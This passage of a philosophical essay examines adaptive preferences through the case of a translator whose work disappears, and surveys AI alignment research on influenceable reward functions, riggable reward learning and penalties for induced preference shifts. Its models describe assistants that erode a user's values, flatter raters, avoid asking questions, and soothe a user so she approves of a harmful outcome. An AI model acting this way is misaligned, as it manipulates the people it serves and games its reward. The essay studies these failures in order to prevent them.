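David Enoch brought a similar idea into the debate about adaptive preferences. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A person has sovereignty if she has the final say about her own life, such as which job to take. She has nonalienation if she lives by values that are really hers. Ana has plenty of sovereignty, because nobody tells her which jobs to accept, but her friend worries that she lacks nonalienation.

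*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) explains why such cases are puzzling. A person may sincerely prefer to put others first, or to care about almost nothing except being productive. Neither preference is objectionable in itself, and other people might come to hold it in ways we would admire. If something is wrong with acting on such a preference, the fault must lie in how the person came to have it. But outside influences shape all our preferences, so we need to know which influences are harmful.

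Enoch proposes that a preference can fail to be autonomous because unjust treatment or conditions shaped it. If women in a village stop wanting an education because the schools have always turned girls away, their preference may not be autonomous, even if nobody meant to affect what they want.

On this proposal, Ana's autonomy may depend on how cheap translation arrived. A company might have built its software from translators' work without paying them what it owed, or a government might have let people who lost their jobs fall into a poverty that it had a duty to prevent. Either injustice could undermine her autonomy if it helped change her mind. If machine translation won a fair competition and she had decent support, her preference might be autonomous on this view even if she is like the fox.

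Suppose two translators lose the same amount of work and unconsciously turn against translating in exactly the same way. One loses her work to a better competitor, the other to publishers who refuse to hire women. On this view, only the second would lack autonomy, which is awkward because nothing in their minds is different. The view that Claudia's autonomy depends on what Mac was planning has the same problem.

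But we draw a similar distinction with consent. A patient who agrees to an operation because she will otherwise die gives valid consent, while someone who hands over her wallet because a robber will otherwise kill her does not, even if she is no more frightened than the patient. So injustice can change what a choice permits others to do, even when the psychology behind the choice is the same.

According to Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Enoch draws a conclusion of this kind, holding that choices based on such preferences don't have the usual protection against interference. If this allowed anyone to interfere, it would be hard on the victims, who would have less say over their lives than luckier people because someone had already treated them unjustly. It is more plausible as a limit on those responsible for the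 injustice. Publishers who refused to hire women couldn't defend themselves by saying that the women no longer wanted the work, but a woman's neighbours would still have no right to overrule her choice of job.

### Three questions about Ana

Calling Ana's values corrupted suggests that she has lost some autonomy, that someone has wronged her, and that other people shouldn't defer to what she now wants. These can be true separately. The storm damaged Natalie's autonomy without wronging her. A rival who tells Ana lies about her prose wrongs her even if she ignores him. And if someone used subliminal messages to make a man like vegetables, he would have grounds for complaint, but his friends should probably still serve him vegetables.

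Ana probably hasn't lost autonomy if the deadlines and the pay put her off translating and she only admitted it later. She probably has if she turned against translating because she could no longer do it, and never noticed. Whether publishers were saving money or plotting against her makes no difference, unless a plotter would also have stopped her from changing her mind. Enoch would add that it matters whether the loss was unjust.

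Intention matters much more to whether anyone has wronged the translator. A publisher who set out to destroy her love of translating would have wronged her even if she ended up happier. Publishers who only wanted cheaper books wronged her if they broke a promise or took advantage of an injustice, but not merely because she changed her mind afterwards.

Others should let her choose her own jobs, because she still has sovereignty over her career, but they don't have to treat her new preference as good evidence of what would make her life go well. The preferences of a schemer's victim are poor evidence because they suit the schemer. The preferences of someone who has adapted are also poor evidence, even if nobody intended the change, because they would have moved towards whatever work was left, good or bad.

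Now suppose the company behind the translation software had foreseen this. Before the launch, one of its researchers wrote a memo predicting that many translators would lose their commissions and that, within a few years, most of them would say they had never much liked the work. The company didn't want this to happen and gained nothing from it. It launched the software because readers would get cheaper books.

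The memo doesn't affect Ana's autonomy, since she would have had the same experiences without it. Murray and Lombrozo's participants judged foresight similarly. When the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump up but didn't intend it, they held the businessman no less responsible. But they held the tourist about half a point more responsible, although he hadn't foreseen that anyone would die.

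Foresight does make the company more answerable. Many philosophers think it is worse to aim at a harm than to accept it as a side effect, but an expected side effect still needs a justification. Cheaper books for millions of readers might be enough. The company would have a weaker defence if it could easily have reduced the harm, say by warning translators early, and decided not to. Miller would ask whether looking out for translators was part of the company's job, as checking the room was part of the caretaker's, and software companies and translators may well disagree about that.

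The company also can't later cite surveys of contented translators to show that its software did no harm, because its own researcher predicted that contentment in the memo.

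## What an AI does when it learns its goals from people who adapt

An AI system can misread contented translators just as the company would. A value learner, a system that infers its goal from people's choices, ratings or statements, treats contentment as information about what to do next. Ana's assistant is a value learner, and when it acts on what it has learned, it can also affect what she will want later.

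The assistant could misjudge Ana even before her preferences change. Once the commissions stop, she takes checking jobs because she can't get anything else, and a system that looks only at her choices will conclude that she likes checking best. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that choices are reliable evidence only about the situations people encounter. Engineers could fix this by having the system consider what other work was available, or ask her. Asking no longer helps once she has adapted, because she will sincerely say that she prefers checking.

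### A model with two jobs

An invented model shows how a value learner might change Ana's values as well as misread them. Suppose translating is worth 10 to her and checking is worth 4. Her assistant can keep translation work available by finding small publishers and bidding to translate their books, and it spends 1 per period on fees and computing to do so. If it stops, she gets no commissions, and the value she places on translating moves halfway towards 3 each period. Her frustration is the gap in value between the best job she can imagine and the best one she can get.

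| Period after the search stops | Value of translating | Value of checking | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.875 | 4 | 0 |

From the fourth period on, checking is the best job she can imagine, so nothing frustrates her.

Now suppose the developers train the assistant to minimise the sum of Ana's frustration, judged by her values in each period, and its own costs. If it stops searching, the sum is 6 + 2.5 + 0.75 = 9.25, however long she goes on checking. If it continues, the sum is 9 over nine periods and 10 over ten. An assistant that plans nine periods ahead will therefore keep searching, and one that plans ten or more ahead will stop. By the values Ana started with, stopping causes her 6 units of frustration every period, or 60 over ten periods, and saves the assistant only 10.

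The assistant doesn't tell her about this, criticize translating or praise checking. She notices only that the commissions have stopped coming. The assistant doesn't need to aim at changing her mind, because it only has to predict correctly that her frustration will fade.

The result depends on what the developers chose to measure. Frustration is a shortfall, and one way to remove it is to wait until the person wants less. If they had measured how much Ana values the job she has, continuing the search would be worth 10 − 1 = 9 per period and stopping it only 4, so the assistant would never stop. But that value is harder to observe, because when Ana gives a job five stars, she may think it is wonderful or may just have stopped expecting anything better. Complaints are easier to count and probably rise and fall with the shortfall.

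### Which of Ana's preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general way to describe such problems. Engineers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward. R stays the same, as if the person's preferences never changed.

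A *dynamic reward* Markov decision process adds a set Θ of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The process is ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) now gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action a can change the person as well as the world. In the model of Ana, θ is the value she places on translating.

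Carroll and his co-authors call a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Ana's case is ambiguous in this sense because the assistant should keep searching if she values translating at 10, but the search is a waste of money if she values it at 3.

We can't always tell from the mathematics which judgement to use, because the same numbers can describe two cases that we judge differently. Suppose a gambler values an evening at the casino at 10 and an evening with friends at 4. If his assistant stops finding him casinos, the value he places on a casino evening falls from 10 to 6.5 to 4.75. His assistant does exactly what Ana's does, but most people would be glad that it did. To object to Ana's assistant and not the gambler's, we need a view about gambling and translating, or about how much say each person had.

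Developers still have to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and the table applies each one to Ana over ten periods. Some refer to inaction, meaning what the assistant does by default. The default could be to continue a search Ana has already set up, or to be switched off, which ends the search.

| Objective | Values used to judge each period | What the assistant does |
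|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has in that period | Stops searching (9.25 against 10) |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Stops (0 against 10) |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Keeps searching (10 against 60) |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one period ahead | Keeps searching (1 against 6) |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had under inaction | Keeps searching if inaction means continuing, stops if it means being switched off |
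| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, which must change only as they would under inaction | The same |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developers consider correct | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could reach | Whatever counts as inaction |

The model uses the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more reward, pursue something similar, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one at first earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore always show them. They also proved a more general result for cases where a person can change only once and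 can't change back. A system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change if her long-run average reward is higher after it than it could be without it. Ana changes gradually, but the same reasoning applies, because the search subtracts 1 in every period forever, while her frustration ends after three.

Judging by the values people end up with makes matters worse in Ana's case, even though people often understand things better in hindsight. The assistant would stop searching even if it planned only two periods ahead. By then translating would be worth 4.75 to her, so in hindsight the loss would come to 0.75 per period, or 1.5 in all, which is less than the 2 subtracted for searching. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective. People rate a reply after reading it, which can reward the chatbot for flattering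 them or hiding something from them.

The initial-reward objective protects Ana in the model, but it would serve her badly if she had since learned that translating didn't suit her. It can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant with this objective helps him become one and keeps urging him on after he finds that he hates it.

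A short horizon also protects Ana at first, because in the next period she loses 1 if the search continues and 6 if it stops. But if she had already gone two periods without commissions, her frustration would have fallen to 0.75, less than the 1 she would lose by searching, so a short-sighted assistant wouldn't restart the search. Short horizons can also hide later harm. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes users' trust over time, which was one reason YouTube explored training its recommender with a longer horizon.

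The objectives that depend on inaction can have odd results. Suppose inaction means that the assistant is switched off, and that Ana would then lose her commissions and her love of translating. The constrained objective requires her values to change just as they would have without the assistant, so it forbids the search because the search would keep her fond of translating. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as making someone's values develop differently than they would have under inaction. By that definition, the assistant influences Ana if it saves her commissions but not if it lets them end.

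Under ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the assistant may depart from inaction only if the result is at least as good by every set of values the person could reach. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that meet this condition, the assistant chooses one that can't be made better by one set of values without becoming worse by another. It could therefore teach Ana a skill that she would be glad of either way. But her earlier and later values conflict over the search, so the assistant defaults to inaction, whether that means searching or not.

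A weighted average is less strict. If Ana's first values get a weight of w and her last values get the rest, stopping lowers the average by 6w per period and searching lowers it by 1, so the assistant keeps searching as long as w is more than a sixth. But someone has to choose w, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes how hard it is to decide how much weight to give a person's past, present and future selves.

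Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no objective that is right in general. They are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose preferences change.

### Keeping up with people's values

Some recent work aims to prevent the opposite problem, in which AI systems hold people to values they have outgrown. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a widely used AI built in 1956 and aligned with the values of the time. The system would still be imposing those values on us, even though we would now consider them repressive.

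Freedman's remedy begins by learning a few basic patterns that together explain how people's preferences differ, then models each person as a short list of weights on those patterns. A "jury" of these models votes on the AI's possible answers. As society changes, developers put some of the original questions to new participants and fit new weights, which takes far fewer resources than retraining the system. Freedman tested this on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

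Freedman designed the method to adapt after values have changed, and points out that it would work just as well if the changes happened in reverse. This is convenient for testing, but it also means that the method can't distinguish moral progress from sour grapes. If developers questioned translators again five years after most commissions had ended, the new jurors might vote for checking, and the system would be tracking their values accurately. Freedman's test used equal numbers of jurors from each period, and under that rule translators questioned before the losses would still have a vote. They would lose it if developers chose jurors only from recent participants.

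### Changes that people welcome at the time

Economists faced a version of this problem long before AI, because they judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compared preferences that depend on the economy to a measuring rod whose length changes with the table it measures. He argued that such a rod could still be useful if we knew the rule by which its length changes.

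Von Weizsäcker's rule is that people lean towards what they already have. Suppose someone lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris. If her preferences are adaptive in his sense, she will still prefer Paris once she is used to living there. More generally, if she prefers y to x when she is used to x, she must also prefer y to x when she is used to y. This covers more than Elster's sour grapes, since habits, some kinds of learning and preferences that never change also fit the rule. But in an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) noted the close relation to Elster's idea.

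He then defined an improvement sequence as a series of situations in which the person prefers each one to the last, judged by the preferences she had at the time. She might welcome every step and still end up back where she started, or somewhere worse, like the man in his earlier example who keeps making exchanges he likes until he has almost nothing. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, which von Weizsäcker published in 2014, reports that improvement sequences never go in circles if preferences are adaptive, but can if they are not.

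We can rank situations even though preferences change, as long as welcome steps never lead in a circle and where people end up doesn't depend on where they started. There is then a function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when a series of welcome steps leads from x to y.

The proof requires further assumptions, such as that preferences are continuous, so a tiny change in what someone has doesn't suddenly reverse them, and that more of everything is always better. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with only three options where the result fails. Someone used to A ranks the options B, A, C. Once she is used to B she ranks them C, B, A, and once she is used to C she ranks them A, C, B. Her preferences are adaptive, but she will willingly move from A to B to C and back to A.

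Ana's two jobs are the kind of case he found hardest to compare. She prefers whichever job she is used to, so neither move looks like an improvement beforehand. He suggested looking for a series of smaller steps. Ana might welcome a checking job that let her rewrite clumsy passages, then one that involved editing a whole story, and then a chance to translate one. If she would welcome each step when it came, and no series of welcome steps led back to checking, we would have a reason to rank translating higher without choosing between her old values and her new ones.

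Such a route may not exist. Von Weizsäcker discusses cases where people's starting point determines where they end up, and they may settle for something better than all the nearby alternatives but not the best they could have. Ana could dislike each small step away from checking and still be happier once she had taken them all.

His theory does give a clear answer about the assistant in the model. Ana still values translating at 10 when the assistant stops searching, so stopping is no improvement by her values at the time, whatever she says later. A rule that allowed only welcome steps would therefore have stopped the assistant from abandoning the search. But it wouldn't have stopped publishers from buying cheap translations, because they weren't acting for her.

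Von Weizsäcker did not want to restrict firms in this way. He saw it as an advantage of markets that a firm can introduce something most people would have voted against but may come to prefer once they have it. This may well be true of readers and machine translation. The argument is weaker for translators who have lost their work, since they may approve only because they have adapted.

### Removing the incentive

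Perhaps engineers could avoid choosing between Ana's values by making sure the assistant gains nothing from changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

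Their method starts from the kind of causal diagram researchers use to look for incentives to manipulate. The training objective leaves out any path to the assistant's reward that runs through what Ana wants. It scores each action as if Ana had the preferences she would have had after some default action. If the default is to keep searching, the calculation holds her value for translating at 10. Stopping then appears to lose 60 over ten periods, so the assistant keeps searching.

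Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long path 1, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary system pushes the person in and takes the short path. A system trained with their objective takes the long path, because its calculations treat the person as still standing there even if pushed. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful, and in many settings it would be. In Ana's case, an assistant trained this way would never wear down her love of translating, but it could still take advantage of the loss if something else did.

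The method also can't prevent changes that happen as side effects. Suppose the search costs 7 per period instead of 1. Stopping it is then better even if translating is always worth 10 to Ana, because her frustration would be only 6 per period. An assistant with a path-specific objective will stop the search, and her preferences will adapt as before, although the assistant had no incentive to change them.

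Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulation where users grew more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and the recommendations stayed nearly as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Elster's example of the fox suggests that preferences often aren't stable in this sense.

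The method also has practical difficulties. Engineers can't determine from experiments alone how much of an action's effect runs along each path, except for effects that occur within a single step, so they have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. Someone also has to choose the default action, which raises the same question as inaction did. The translation software that ended Ana's commissions had no incentive to change her, so with this method it would still have translated the same books at the same price.

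*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses a related worry about assistants that work for someone in many contexts. An assistant that earns more reward in some contexts than in others may steer the person into giving instructions that are easy to satisfy. The paper builds on work by Elliott Thornley and proposes giving the assistant no preference between sequences of contexts. It would do its best whatever Ana asked for, but would not rank a future in which she asks for translations against one in which she asks for checking. This removes the assistant's reason to steer her towards checking, but also gives it no reason to make sure she can still choose translating.

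### Learning a goal without steering it

A value learner may also be able to affect what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. They compare such a system to a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. She will ask her mother even if doing so carries a penalty of 1, which leaves her with 9, although the penalty lowers her reward whichever career is right.

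They call a learning process riggable if the system's actions can change which goal it should expect to learn, on average. Ana's assistant has a riggable process if it plans to ask her in ten periods which job she prefers and to judge its work by her answer. If it keeps searching, she will say translating, but if it stops, she will say checking, which is easier to provide. The assistant can therefore choose her answer by deciding whether to keep searching, just as the child can choose a parent.

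An unriggable process rules this out, but it can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program's goal is for White or Black to win, and the program plays the side the coin picks. Before the toss, the program can choose to have its goal reversed, so that it aims for the other side to win. Both goals remain equally likely, so the process is still unriggable. But the program will choose the reversal, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

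Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger condition, which they call uninfluenceable: the goal must depend only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not change. One way to meet this condition is to define the goal by what would have happened without the system. Suppose we tell the system to do whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. It could then write the instructions itself. Nothing it puts in the envelope will change its goal if we instead tell it to do what someone would have written had we never switched it on.

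In one of their experiments, a simulated robot could collect money or a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 if the robot's goal was to be a banker, and the stethoscope was worth 1 if its goal was to be a doctor. It could ask its parents which goal it should have, and both would have said "doctor". The robot with a riggable process learned not to ask, because while its goal was uncertain it could count half the value of the money. It expected a total of 4.9, but by the correct standard it earned −0.1. The robot with an uninfluenceable process fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. Similarly, an assistant might learn not to ask Ana whether she misses translating, because a yes would make its job harder.

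The envelope solution works less well for Ana. Suppose her assistant must serve the preferences she would have had if nobody had switched it on. The publishers would still have stopped commissioning translations, so she might still have come to prefer checking. The assistant would then learn an adapted preference without having influenced it. To avoid this, its developers would have to ask what she would want if publishers had never bought the translation software, which is a question about an entire industry.

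Armstrong and colleagues also note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An assistant that could never steer Ana away from translating might also be one she couldn't correct if she honestly changed her mind.

### Better-informed versions of Ana

All these methods leave open whose judgement the assistant should ultimately trust. Gabriel compares several options, including people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, and the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational. He warns against relying on revealed preferences, partly because they are adaptive. Citing Sen's work on deprived people, he argues that an AI that follows such preferences could be acting on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

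Informed preferences would correct some of this. If Ana prefers checking because she thinks no publisher will commission a translation again, a better-informed Ana would know about the occasional openings. But Gabriel points out that, on Hume's view of rationality, a fully informed and perfectly rational person can pursue any goal. After many periods in the model, translating is worth about 3 to Ana and checking 4. She could learn every fact about both jobs and still rank them that way, because she hasn't made a mistake about either.

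*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that when people's preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. An AI that tries to infer what these people would want if they knew more therefore has no reason to favour either set. For this reason, the paper treats informed preferences as only a partial solution.

Asking Ana to reflect may not help either. Like Friedman's obedient wife, she would judge by standards that may have adapted too, so she could end up endorsing the change. *Constructive Alignment* raises the related problem that if people have preferences at several levels, it isn't clear which level an AI should treat as authoritative. Ana's lasting values might overrule a passing dislike of translating, but those values can adapt too.

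A defender of idealisation could reply that Ana isn't properly idealised if she only reads about translating from inside the life she has now. She should have her lost options back, spend time in both jobs, and know how losing one of them affected her. That would bring her closer to the idealised people Dai and Christiano had in mind.

This is a good reply. Suppose that, in the model, when translating becomes available again, its value to Ana moves halfway back towards 10 each period. After one period it would rise from about 3 to 6.5, and she would again prefer translating. Giving her more information would never have shown this. If its value stayed at 3 however long she translated, we would have much better grounds for thinking that she no longer cared for it. The real assistant would have to predict which would happen, and if its only records date from after she adapted, it may predict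 that she would dislike every novel she tried.

The trial could also be biased. If people lean towards what they are used to, as von Weizsäcker thinks, Ana may prefer whichever job she tried last. An idealised Ana could try the jobs in both orders, but she might give a different answer each time. She could still notice the bias and allow for it, which the actual Ana cannot do after years in only one job.

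*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests relying less on preferences and more on the values and reasons behind them. It describes people as evaluating their options by several values, weighing these against one another, and then deciding. An assistant that understood Ana this way might notice that she still praises good translations for the judgement they show, and ask why this no longer counts in her own work. Where her preferences conflict over time, the assistant could also follow the standards we expect of someone in its role. A good careers adviser, for example, would probably mention a novel that needed a translator even to a client who seemed happy without such work.

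It is harder to say what the assistant should do for Ana's niece. She never had the option of translating novels, so the assistant has no lost option to restore, and there are very many lives she might have led. An idealised niece could in principle try them all, but the real niece has time for only a few. The assistant could tell her about literary translation, falconry, or a thousand other things she has never thought of doing, but it can't tell from her present preferences which of them would be worth her while.

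## How the change could be detected and limited

Ana's assistant sees only what she chooses now, so it can't tell whether her values have adapted to her options. Researchers could learn more by tracking her options and values together, starting before the options change. They wouldn't need to find anyone who had tried to influence her.

### Comparison with a baseline

Claiming that a system changed a person's preferences requires saying what those preferences would have been without it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this for systems that choose which posts or videos people see. A company could use this method before switching to a new recommender.

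The method starts from records of the lists that earlier recommenders showed each user and the item she picked from each. The records don't contain her preferences, so the researchers assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. They describe her tastes with a set of numbers, u, and each item with a set of numbers, x, on the same scales. The item is worth u·x to her, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Her chance of picking it is proportional to its share of the list multiplied by e^(βu·x), where a higher β means that she picks her favourites more consistently.

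A neural network learns to estimate a user's next preferences from her history. The training data doesn't include her true preferences, so training adjusts the network whenever its estimate makes her actual choice unlikely. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers simulate a user choosing from a list it recommends, add that choice to her history and estimate her preferences again. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of possible futures.

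They compare these futures with two baselines: the preferences the user started with, and those she would develop if the recommender picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally the baseline would be the tastes she would develop if she could see everything and fully control what she came to like, but nobody can collect such data. They then judge the items she picks by the baseline preferences as well as by her acquired ones. A recommender looks suspicious if she loves what it shows her but would have disliked it on either baseline.

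Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. These users move towards whatever preferences are convenient given the items they expect to see, rather like Elster's fox. The table shows how much the users got from each of three recommenders.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by natural shifts |
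|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-term engagement and both baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences users ended up with, and lowest when judged by either baseline. Adding the baselines to its training reduced engagement somewhat but kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

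The researchers calculated these scores with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When they instead trained a long-term recommender on an estimated model of the users, that model put the recommender's total over the three measures at 7.17, more than twice its true total of 3.36. The estimated model still ranked this recommender well below the version trained with the baselines. Real people would be harder to model, since their tastes also depend on what they believe about the world. A momentary inclination to pick an item is also quite different from a view about what makes work worth doing.

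A random selection from today's job market would contain hardly any translations, so Ana might come to prefer checking under the random baseline too. The assistant would then seem to have changed nothing. Compared with a market without the translation software, her values would seem to have changed a great deal. Whoever picks the baseline therefore decides whether to investigate the assistant, the software or neither. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right comparison depends on the context, and suggests that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. It also warns against using a world without intervention as the standard when discrimination or addiction was already shaping people's lives.

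### The danger of freezing people's values

Penalising every departure from a baseline could stop people from changing when they ought to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* puts this worry into a model of one person and her assistant:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

In the paper's model, a person's values move towards the assistant's record of them at rate α and towards the values that would suit present conditions at rate w, while the assistant updates its record at rate λ. If conditions drift steadily, her values end up (α + λ)/(λw) time steps behind them. With the paper's default settings of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for w, she is 40 steps behind. She would be 20 steps behind if the assistant did not influence her values (α = 0), and 22 if it updated its record ten times as fast.

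So an assistant should keep its picture of Ana up to date. But the model measures her utility by how closely her values fit her conditions. By that measure, once the translation jobs have gone, she is better off the sooner she stops caring about them. The paper says it makes no ethical claims and grants that resisting social change can be morally necessary. Its equations describe the loss of utility from holding people back, but they don't determine which changes are worth resisting.

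This is a good reason to treat a baseline as an alarm rather than a limit. Carroll and colleagues say that a large departure should lead to further investigation, because their list of safe changes will inevitably leave out some good ones. If the investigation finds that Ana has learned something about herself, there is no need to stop her.

### Asking before, during and after

Memories can shift along with circumstances, as those of Laurin's smokers did, so researchers should question translators before they lose any work.

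Such a study also needs a follow-up measurement and a comparison group that spends as much time thinking about the questions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured people's value priorities before and after a conversation with a language model, and again in a third phase. The model was told to leave the recommendation to the participant, and its prompt named no values, but priorities still moved towards personal concerns. A comparison group answered the same questions and read points attributed to an AI without discussing them. Their priorities moved less, and in a different direction. By the third phase, no difference between the groups was statistically significant. With only the first two measurements, the researchers could have mistaken a passing shift for a lasting one. They still couldn't tell whether the shift came from the conversation itself or from the extra time people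 spent thinking.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots meant to change participants' moral judgements did so, and that the changes were still present 14 days later. Two weeks can therefore be too short to see a shift fade, although the study tested persuasion and so doesn't show how long Ana's change would last.

How a question is asked can also affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Researchers should therefore use several formats, keep the wording constant, and give the same questionnaire to people whose options haven't changed.

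Comparing people with and without an AI system is difficult because a person's options can depend on what other people use. *Constructive Alignment* cites a trial in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less polarised and felt better. But a translator who gave up AI would not regain work from publishers that had switched to it. A useful comparison would have to be between whole markets, such as languages in which publishers adopt machine translation early and those in which they adopt it late.

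### Giving the option back

Researchers could also adapt Elster's test of the returning labourer by offering some former translators a book to translate. A comparison group would get new checking work for the same hourly pay, because any change of routine might cheer people up.

If the first group didn't regain an interest in translating, the result would be hard to interpret. After five years, Ana may be slow and out of practice, and may dislike translating because she is now bad at it. The editor who used to improve her drafts may have retired, and the colleagues she argued with about sentences may have moved to other work. A commission would give her translating to do, but it wouldn't bring those people back. Similarly, paying a month's rent for the Spanish group's old room wouldn't bring back the five members who prefer their AI tutor.

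People also have a reason not to let themselves want something they know they will lose in three months. If they do start to want it, the experiment may leave them unhappier than before. Researchers would need to warn participants of this risk before they agree, although those most worried about it might then decline.

### Asking people to endorse the change

Colburn's idea of a covert explanation suggests a different experiment. Researchers could explain to some former translators how losing an option can turn people against it, then ask whether they still stand by their preference for checking. If many no longer did, the explanation might have revealed something to them, or it might just have made them discontented. To tell the difference, researchers could give another group an equally plausible reason to distrust their old love of translating, such as the years they had spent training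 for it. If each group abandoned the preference it had been given reason to distrust, the experiment would mostly have measured suggestibility.

Even sincere endorsement of a change may be unreliable, because the person's standards may have adapted too, as those of Friedman's obedient wife had. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' work on changing reward functions, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, feels no guilt and sincerely approves of what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request. If final approval were enough, a system could secure it by changing what the person approves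 of.

Retraining the system on fresh answers may not help, since someone whose values have become locked in may ask to stay as she is. Researchers could instead ask Ana in advance what she would think of a future self who said she had never cared for translating. Her answer would preserve a standard she might later lose. But she would be giving it without ever having done much checking, so it shouldn't settle the matter either.

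### Measuring the options themselves

Another approach measures what Ana can still do, rather than her opinions. In AI safety, the best-known version is attainable utility preservation, described in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). This method discourages an AI system from making large changes to its own ability to achieve other goals.

As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, the designers first choose a set of auxiliary goals and a default action a₀, such as doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the system could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty for an action is

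λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

where a larger λ makes the system more cautious. This is one common way of scaling the penalty, and it works if all rewards are positive.

The formula concerns the system's own options, so engineers who wanted to protect Ana's options would have to calculate what she could achieve. Suppose she could get 10 from translating, 6 from teaching and 4 from checking if the assistant carried on as usual, but 2, 6 and 5 if it closed her account with a network of small publishers. The sizes of the changes add up to 8 + 0 + 1 = 9, or 0.45 after dividing by 20. If closing the account saved the assistant 1, the assistant would leave it open whenever λ was above about 2.2.

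The penalty counts improvements as well as losses, so an assistant that raised the value of teaching from 6 to 15 would receive the same 0.45 penalty. This makes the assistant less inclined to manipulate or hold on to particular capabilities, but it also discourages it from giving Ana new options.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour in gridworlds (simple simulated environments), even when the auxiliary goals were random. This is encouraging for designers who don't know what people value. Random goals would help less with Ana's loss, because few of them depend on a market for literary translation. If 5 goals out of 1,000 each lost 8, the average change would be 0.04. A trivial inconvenience that took 0.1 from every goal would count for more than the end of her career.

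Empowerment measures how much control a person has over what happens next. Researchers often calculate it as the mutual information between her actions A and the resulting states S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

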